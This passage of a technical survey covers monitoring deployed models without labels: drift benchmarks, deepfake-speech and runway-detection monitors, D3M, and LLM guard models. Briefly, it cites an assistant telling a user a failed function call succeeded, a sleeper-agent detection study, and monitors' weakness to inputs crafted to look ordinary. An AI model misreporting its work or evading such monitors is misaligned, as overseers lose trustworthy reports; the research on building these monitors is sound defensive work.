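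The smaller loss of accuracy is weak evidence that updating helps, because the drifting and stable series come from different sources. For example, 44 heart recordings from two of the data sets are all in the stable group. Some of the loss may therefore come from harder anomalies rather than drift. Methods that were already inaccurate on the stable series also had less accuracy to lose.

Zhu and colleagues tested detectors on streams with known drift. The data come from optical sensors that record flying insects, and changes in temperature cause the drift. About 1.2% of the points are anomalies. STORM is the family of neighbour-counting methods by Angiulli and Fassetti, and DyMETER is Zhu and colleagues' own method, which adjusts a trained network for each input. The AUROCs were:

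| Type of drift | STORM | Nearest neighbours | MemStream | DyMETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Incremental | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Incremental and gradual | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Incremental and recurring | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.84 |

STORM was worse than chance on all four streams. MemStream did well on two and much worse than chance on the others. The poor results are surprising, since a memory that admits normal-looking points should be able to follow slow drift, and the paper doesn't explain them. On two sets of network records, MemStream's AUROC was 0.98 and 0.99, so success on one kind of stream is weak evidence of success on another.

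### Why the sliding-window distance did best among updating methods

Parrino and colleagues don't explain why SWKNN beat the other updating methods, but their published settings suggest it was partly because SWKNN needs no radius. MCOD and LEAP each used one radius, R, for all series, chosen from 0.5, 1 and 2. If *D* channels are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, two ordinary points are typically about √(2*D*) apart. That is 2 for two channels, 8.7 for 38 and 22 for 248. Real channels are correlated, which reduces these distances, but one radius still can't suit all the series. With the chosen values of 1 for MCOD and 2 for LEAP, many ordinary points in series with many channels would have had no neighbours.

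The choice of K probably helped too. SWKNN used K = 40 in a window of 64 points, while MCOD used K = 5 in a window of 1,024. If a fault produces 100 similar readings in a row, far from all earlier ones, MCOD flags only the first five, because the sixth already has five neighbours. SWKNN gives the first 40 a high score. But it also gives high scores to the first 40 normal readings after the fault, because by then the window contains only faulty ones. This doesn't happen after a fault of 20 readings, because 44 normal readings are still in the window.

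No experiment in the paper isolates either effect. *Anomaly detection in streaming data* (Iglesias Vázquez, Hartl and colleagues, 2023) also replaced the yes-or-no test with the K-th neighbour distance, for a fair comparison with methods that produce continuous scores. Running MCOD and SWKNN with the same K and window, and a suitable R for each series, would show how much of the difference comes from the score alone.

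The settings may also have lowered MemStream's accuracy, though it was among the four best updating methods along with SDOstream and MCOD. It stored only 32 vectors and added new ones only if their score was below 0.001. In one of Bhatia and colleagues' tests, a threshold of 0.1 or lower gave the same AUROC as a memory that never changed. MemStream may therefore have rarely updated its memory in StrAD.

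### Explanations for the lead of methods trained once

Parrino and colleagues offer two hypotheses for the overall gap. The main one is that updating methods look for unusual single points, while many real anomalies are unusual sequences of fairly ordinary values. For example, a method can detect a heartbeat at the wrong moment by examining a stretch of the signal, but not by scoring each reading separately. The results on single-point anomalies support this hypothesis, although that comparison covers a different selection of series.

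Their other hypothesis is that large neural networks capture patterns that simple updating methods miss. This can't be the whole explanation, because plain nearest-neighbour search against the training segment, which has no more capacity than SWKNN, was among the four best methods trained once.

A fixed reference set may have another advantage. In the paper, nearest-neighbour search and LOF were more accurate when they compared points only with the training segment than with the whole series. Similar anomalies in the whole series are each other's neighbours, which makes them harder to detect, and the training segment contains fewer of them. A sliding window can have the same problem when an anomaly lasts or soon repeats.

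In StrAD, therefore, the tested methods that were trained once did better overall than those that kept updating, but this doesn't mean that updating makes a detector worse, because the two groups also differ in their models, inputs and tuning. A direct test would run the same detector with the same inputs and settings, once with a fixed reference set and once with a sliding one.

### Benchmarks with controlled drift

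Synthetic data let researchers control drift and anomalies separately. *Revisiting Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2024) introduces a generator that does this and uses it to create 76 data sets with sudden, gradual or incremental drift. On these, it compares nine streaming detectors with four ordinary detectors rebuilt periodically from recent data. StrAD includes no periodically rebuilt detectors, which fall between those trained once and those updated continuously.

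The generator also separates global anomalies from local ones. A global anomaly is far from all other points, while a local one is unusual only compared with a dense group nearby, like the strange picture near the deer cluster described earlier. The paper notes that distance-based and tree-based methods usually find only global anomalies.

*Revisiting Streaming Anomaly Detection* also calls it a serious mistake to rank scores over a whole stream if the detector changes along the way, because this compares scores from different models. Suppose ordinary points score 1 and anomalies score 2 before a drift, but 3 and 6 after it. The AUROC is 1 within each period. If both periods contain the same number of points of each kind, the AUROC over the whole stream is only 0.75, because the early anomalies score below the later ordinary points. Ntroumpogiannis and colleagues avoid this by averaging the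 AUROCs of separate windows.

The lower figure, however, is the relevant one for a monitor with a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, it would flag every anomaly, but also every ordinary point after the drift. A good average over separate windows can hide this problem.

Iglesias Vázquez and colleagues compare eight methods, including SWKNN, SDOstream and a version of SDOstream that never updates. They find that the best choice depends on whether anomalies are local, whether past data define what is normal, and how strong and frequent the drift is. The role of past data matters most for shift monitoring. In one of their examples, the test data contain two clusters that are absent from the training data. A detector that looks only for isolated points misses both clusters, but one that compares new points with past data can flag them.

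### Relevance to deployed models

None of these benchmarks tests a distance-based monitor on the embeddings of a deployed model. StrAD's data sets average between 2 and 248 channels, mostly sensor readings, and the updating methods it tested used short windows. An embedding monitor might use 768 dimensions and a window of 100,000 embeddings. The order of readings matters in a sensor series, but successive inputs to a model may come from unrelated users. Methods that recognise sequences may then lose their advantage, and StrAD's results for single-point anomalies would be more relevant.

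The labels also mark events such as machine faults, cyberattacks and abnormal heartbeats, not inputs on which a model fails. A model may handle unusual inputs well, as in Rainey and colleagues' radar tests, and may fail on ordinary-looking ones after concept shift.

A detector loses accuracy in these benchmarks if it keeps flagging a new kind of ordinary input, even though a monitor for distribution shift should keep flagging it. A detector that ranks highly because it adapts quickly could therefore be a poor choice for detecting shift.

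## Results from monitoring deployed models without labels

A monitor for a deployed model is most useful if its alarms coincide with the model's errors. Few studies have measured whether they do, and most of those replay labelled test data instead of following a live stream.

### Deepfake-speech detectors

A deepfake-speech detector classifies recordings as genuine or fake. In *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026) added a monitor to four such detectors without changing the detectors. All four use the same large speech network followed by one of two classifiers, AASIST or MHFA, and represent each recording as an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Two were trained on ASVspoof 2019, a public collection of genuine and fake speech, and two on its successor, ASVspoof 5.

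The monitor summarises the training embeddings as two clouds, one of genuine recordings and one of fakes, and measures a new recording's Mahalanobis distance to each. A recording counts as close to a cloud if its distance is within the range that covers 95% of that cloud's own training recordings. There are four possible results:

| Close to genuine speech | Close to known fakes | Region | Consequence |
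|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | known genuine | the detector's decision stands |
| no | yes | known fake | the detector's decision stands |
| yes | yes | borderline | alert |
| no | no | novel | alert |

An alert sends the recording for review, whatever the detector decided.

Many directions in the embedding space have almost no variance, so a plain Mahalanobis distance would turn tiny deviations along them into huge distances. Prokeš and colleagues therefore replace each covariance matrix Σ with 0.1Σ + 0.9λI, where λ is the average variance and I is the identity matrix. This gives those directions a variance of about 0.9λ.

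They tested each detector on both ASVspoof collections and on In-the-Wild, a more realistic set of recordings. The table gives the alert rate, followed in brackets by the detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the threshold where it misjudges genuine and fake recordings equally often:

| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, trained on ASVspoof 2019 | 17.9% (0.1%) | 23.2% (10.9%) | 75.5% (7.0%) |
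| MHFA, trained on ASVspoof 2019 | 21.0% (1.4%) | 20.3% (17.5%) | 58.3% (7.3%) |
| AASIST, trained on ASVspoof 5 | 99.7% (7.8%) | 78.0% (3.6%) | 90.7% (8.6%) |
| MHFA, trained on ASVspoof 5 | 95.1% (18.2%) | 81.1% (4.4%) | 79.5% (18.2%) |

The alert rate is a poor guide to the error rate. When the MHFA detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 was applied to ASVspoof 5, its error rate rose from 1.4% to 17.5%, but its alert rate fell slightly. In-the-Wild recordings caused almost three times as many alerts as ASVspoof 5 but fewer than half as many errors.

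The alert rates of 78% and 81% on ASVspoof 5 are surprising because both detectors were trained on that collection. However, its training and test parts share no speakers or synthesis tools, and Prokeš and colleagues also point to its wide variety of codecs (methods of compressing audio) and recording conditions. Both genuine and fake recordings drifted from the training data. The thresholds may also contribute to the high rates, because the team set them on the training recordings. Setting them on held-out recordings of the training speakers would show how much this matters.

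Individual alerts were more informative than the overall rate. The most dangerous error is a fake that the detector accepts as genuine without an alert. Such errors become rarer under any monitor that raises many alerts, so the last column estimates how many would remain if the monitor raised the same number of alerts at random:

| Detector and test data | Fakes accepted without a monitor | Alert rate | Fakes accepted with the monitor | Fakes accepted with random alerts |
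|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHFA (2019) on ASVspoof 2019 | 5.5% | 21.0% | 0.22% | 4.3% |
| AASIST (5) on ASVspoof 5 | 32.3% | 78.0% | 0.02% | 7.1% |
| MHFA (5) on In-the-Wild | 61.7% | 79.5% | 0.02% | 12.7% |
| AASIST (5) on ASVspoof 2019 | 59.4% | 99.7% | 0.15% | 0.18% |

In the first three rows, the monitor caught far more of the accepted fakes than chance would, but in the last row it did little more than send everything for review.

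The monitor was less useful when the detector called genuine recordings fake. On ASVspoof 5, the detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 made wrong decisions without an alert on 3.4% and 3.7% of recordings, and almost all of these errors were of this kind. The genuine recordings had drifted into the region of known fakes, where the monitor doesn't raise an alert.

### Why shift and harm come apart

A model's error rate is

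E = ∫ *e*(*x*) *p*(*x*) d*x*,

where *p*(*x*) is the distribution of inputs and *e*(*x*) is the probability that the model is wrong on input *x*. A distance-based monitor responds when *p*(*x*) moves into regions with few stored points. The error rate rises when inputs move to regions where *e*(*x*) is higher, or when *e*(*x*) itself rises because the correct answers have changed. These need not be the same regions.

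Suppose a monitor flags 1% of ordinary camera-trap pictures and the classifier gets 5% of them wrong. In one park, a new camera supplies 40% of the pictures. They all lie far from the training data, but the animals are as easy to recognise as before. In another park, 20% of the pictures show a newly arrived species of deer. It looks so much like the local one that its embeddings fall among the familiar deer, and the classifier always gives it the wrong name. For every 1,000 pictures, the results are:

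| Situation | Flags | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 10 | 50 |
| New camera | 406 | 50 |
| New deer species | 10 | 240 |

An alarm based on the number of flags would go off in the first park but not in the second. The engineer can find the second problem only by labelling some unflagged pictures as well.

### Finding runways during landing

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of mismatch in real tests. They monitored a small network that locates the runway in pictures taken during an aircraft's landing approach. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it inaccurately or marked something else. By this strict standard, the network failed on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images.

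They tried three monitors. An operating-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the range the system was designed for. An image monitor flags an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is outside the usual range in the training data. An activation monitor draws boxes around the network's internal values for correct detections on training data and flags new values that fall outside them. None of the three uses neighbour distances, but the last two also compare new inputs with training data.

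Dario and colleagues then altered the test images artificially. Adding up their figures for correct and false rejections gives these flag rates:

| Test images | Network errors | Flagged by image monitor | Flagged by activation monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 19.1% | 10.6% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 78.6% | 14.3% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 100% | 13.2% |

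Fog quadrupled the image monitor's flags but raised the error rate by only six percentage points, while frosted blur nearly doubled the error rate and left the number of flags almost unchanged.

The activation monitor barely responded to strong noise, even though the network failed on four images in five. This is possibly because the monitor only checks runways the network has detected, so it has nothing to check when the network finds none.

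On unaltered images, the activation monitor was more useful than the image monitor. The network was wrong on 38% of the images the activation monitor flagged, compared with 21% for the image monitor, which is hardly better than flagging images at random. Dario and colleagues note that unusual activations can come from an unusual input or from the network making an error on an ordinary one, so they argue that researchers should judge activation monitors by whether they detect the network's errors, not by whether they identify out-of-distribution inputs.

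With all three monitors running, the system caught about half of the errors on unaltered images but rejected 41% of the images. Among the images it accepted, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many usable images for safety-critical deployment.

Distance scores also give no guarantee against inputs or models optimised to look ordinary.

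### Disagreement among plausible models

D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) is meant to ignore harmless shifts by looking at predictions instead of distances. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that many models could fit the training data about equally well. If these models also agree on new inputs, the shift probably doesn't matter for the task, but if they disagree, the training data did not determine the right answer and the deployed model may be wrong.

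The method has three stages:

1. **Train.** The engineer trains the network with a Bayesian last layer, which produces a probability distribution over the class scores for each input instead of a single set of scores. The deployed model's prediction is the class with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibrate.** The program draws a batch of *m* held-out ordinary inputs and samples K alternative sets of predictions for them. It records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the deployed model. Repeating this for many batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
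3. **Deploy.** The program computes the same maximum for *m* new inputs and raises an alarm if it is above the 1 − α quantile of the calibration values.

For example, suppose three sampled sets disagree with the deployed model on 4%, 6% and 10% of a new batch. The maximum is 10%. If 95% of calibration batches had a maximum below 14%, the method raises no alarm at α = 0.05.

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of the method that searches every model with low enough training error. Let ε_p be the highest rate at which any of these models disagrees with the deployed one on training-like data, and ε_q the highest rate on deployment data. If none of these models disagrees with the deployed one more often on deployment data than on training-like data, the false-alarm probability is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the amount of training data. If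 ε_q is larger than ε_p, the method detects the shift with high probability, given enough training data and deployment inputs. It needs fewer deployment inputs when the shift causes more disagreement.

The idealised method fails if disagreement rises for some plausible models but the maximum disagreement does not. Suppose one plausible model's disagreement rises from 1% to 4%, while another disagrees on 6% of inputs both before and after the shift. The maximum stays at 6%, and collecting more inputs doesn't help. A more accurate deployed model makes this less likely, because the plausible models can then differ less.

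The proofs cover two classes and assume that the correct label for each input stays the same, so they exclude concept shift. The practical version samples only from the last layer and may draw models that fit the training data badly, so the guarantees don't strictly apply to it. The guarantee about harmless shifts covers only those that cause no extra disagreement among plausible models, but accuracy can stay the same even when disagreement increases.

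In the camera-trap example, D3M would not flag the new camera if the sampled predictions still agreed. But it would also miss the new deer, because inputs whose embeddings resemble earlier ones produce similar predictions.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts that reduce accuracy: heart-disease records from different hospitals, tissue slides from different hospitals (Camelyon17), and CIFAR-10.1, a set of new pictures that differ only subtly from CIFAR-10. They compared it with Detectron, which trains models to disagree on the new inputs, and with relative Mahalanobis distance, among other methods. With α = 0.10, the detection rates were:

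| Data | Inputs per test | D3M | Detectron | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 38% | 24% | 11% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 69% | 82% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 40% | 37% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 89% | 97% | 16% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 99% | 96% | 89% |

On CIFAR-10.1, the distance-based method raised alarms less often than the 10% false-alarm rate α allows on unshifted data, so it did not detect this harmful shift. It did much better on tissue slides, where differences in staining change the images more visibly, but it needed more inputs than D3M.

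D3M's results were unstable. On the heart data with 50 inputs, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs. The method also depends on a temperature setting that controls how varied the sampled predictions are. If the temperature is too high, D3M can detect every shift but also raise an alarm on every ordinary batch.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicted whether patients would die within 14 days. The model was trained on data collected before 2018, and its performance hardly declined on later patients. D3M raised few alarms about this harmless shift compared with the other methods. The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, which reduced performance considerably. All the methods detected this second shift, so the main evidence for D3M's advantage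 comes from the harmless one.

### Storage and computation

The three approaches differ greatly in what they must store and compute. The estimates below assume 100,000 stored embeddings of 768 numbers for exhaustive nearest-neighbour search, the two clouds of the speech monitor, and 1,000 sampled sets of predictions over ten classes for D3M:

| | Nearest neighbours | Two Mahalanobis clouds | D3M |
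|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | 154 MB of embeddings | about 8 MB of means and matrices | last layer and one threshold |
| Extra work per input | 154 million operations | about 4 million operations | about 20,000 random draws |
| Class labels for reference data | not needed | needed | needed for training |
| Change to the model | none | none | Bayesian last layer |
| Result | a score for each input | a region for each input | a decision for each batch |

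D3M draws two sets of samples, one to estimate the average prediction and one to measure disagreement, so 1,000 sets and ten classes require 20,000 draws. It needs no training data after calibration, which helps when privacy rules restrict access to medical records. Detectron needs the training data throughout deployment and must fine-tune a model for each check.

Of the three monitors, only the nearest-neighbour monitor can easily use a sliding window, because it can replace stored points one at a time. It also returns the stored examples closest to each flagged input, which can help find the cause.

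### Outlier scores for language models

Monitors for language models can score the prompt, the response or both. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava et al., 2026) tests whether outlier scores help a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe. Existing guard models were trained on vast amounts of safety data, so the researchers trained their own on a restricted set and tested them on seven kinds of failure that the set excluded. In one kind, a software function returns an error but the assistant tells the user that it succeeded. The function calls in the training set had all succeeded and were all labelled safe.

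At a low false-positive rate on ordinary safe conversations, the guard model alone caught 39% of the failures on average. Adding a Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, raised this to 45%. This gain was larger than the gain from using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters.

Unfamiliar conversations can also be harmless. The benchmark therefore includes 500 acceptable conversations translated into Swahili, so any flag on them is a false alarm. Feng and colleagues suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data so that they stop looking unusual, much as an engineer can add checked inputs to a fixed reference set.

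*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) also uses Mahalanobis distance. It averages the token vectors from a guard model's second-to-last layer and flags prompts whose average is far from both the safe and the unsafe training examples. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares each response with the average embedding of known safe responses. It sets its threshold to maximise the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which requires labelled examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect.

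*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) uses nearest neighbours to look for responses that the prompt doesn't support. The test pools the activations for all tokens in a prompt and its response, then counts, across all prompt tokens, how many of their *k* nearest neighbours are also prompt tokens. If the two sets have the same distribution, the expected count is *kn*₁(*n*₁ − 1)/(*n* − 1), where *n*₁ is the number of prompt tokens and *n* the total. With 200 prompt tokens, 50 response tokens and *k* = 5, this is about 799, compared with 1,000 if the two sets are completely separate.

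The theory behind this test assumes independent points, but the activations of neighbouring tokens depend strongly on one another, so its p-values may be unreliable for text. The same count could be used to test for drift by comparing a window of recent prompts with a training sample.

Little of the language-model research from 2025 and 2026 uses a sliding window, and none of these four methods does. Three compare new text with a fixed reference, and ASK-NN compares two parts of the same exchange. Their results are therefore evidence about outlier scores for language models, but not about how those scores behave as traffic drifts.

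### Techniques reported in use

Nearest-neighbour monitoring also appears to be uncommon in industry. Naveed and colleagues sort the detection techniques in their sources into nine groups, none of which is nearest-neighbour outlier detection. The closest group, comparing embeddings, is among the less common. The most common are thresholds on chosen metrics, measures of distance between whole distributions, fixed rules, and language models that grade outputs. Companies don't publish everything they use, so embedding comparison may be more common in practice than in these sources.

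There is little evidence of how well these techniques work in practice. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only 9 report an evaluation in production. Most of the 45 are websites for monitoring tools.

Detection and alerting are largely automatic, but people still do most of the investigation. The difficulty mentioned most often, in 31 of the 94 sources, is working out which part of a system caused a problem.

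### Finding the cause of an alarm

Suppose a bank uses a deepfake-speech detector on customer calls, and its monitor raises an alarm at 17 flags in a slide of 500, the limit used earlier. About five of the flags are probably due to chance, so the engineer looks for something the other twelve have in common.

The engineer should first rule out a **data fault**, because the check is quick and requires no labels. The engineer compares the flagged recordings with ordinary ones by length, volume, sampling rate, software version and phone line. If twelve of them came through one line that began sending audio at the wrong sampling rate that morning, the engineer repairs the line and runs the recordings through the detector again. The faulty recordings should stay out of the reference set, or the monitor will treat the same fault as normal in future.

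If the audio is intact, the twelve callers may belong to a **new user group**, such as customers of a branch that has just opened in Portugal. The bank can call them back to confirm their identities and then check the detector's decisions. Even if all twelve decisions are correct, the error rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. About 300 correct decisions in a row would lower that limit to 1%. The bank can then add some of these recordings to the fixed reference set. If the detector often mistakes these customers for fakes, their calls need human review until the bank has retrained it.

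The third possibility is **real novelty**, which here would be fakes from a voice generator created after the detector was trained. The bank should review similar calls by hand, even if the detector classified these twelve correctly. It should also search for earlier calls with similar embeddings that the monitor did not flag.

*Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (Davalas, Michail and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for retraining. A device stores suspicious inputs in a buffer and sends them to a central server, where an expert labels them. The server retrains the model on a mix of new and older examples, so that it retains what it learned earlier, and sends it back to the device. After such an update, the bank would also have to recompute the monitor's stored embeddings and thresholds.
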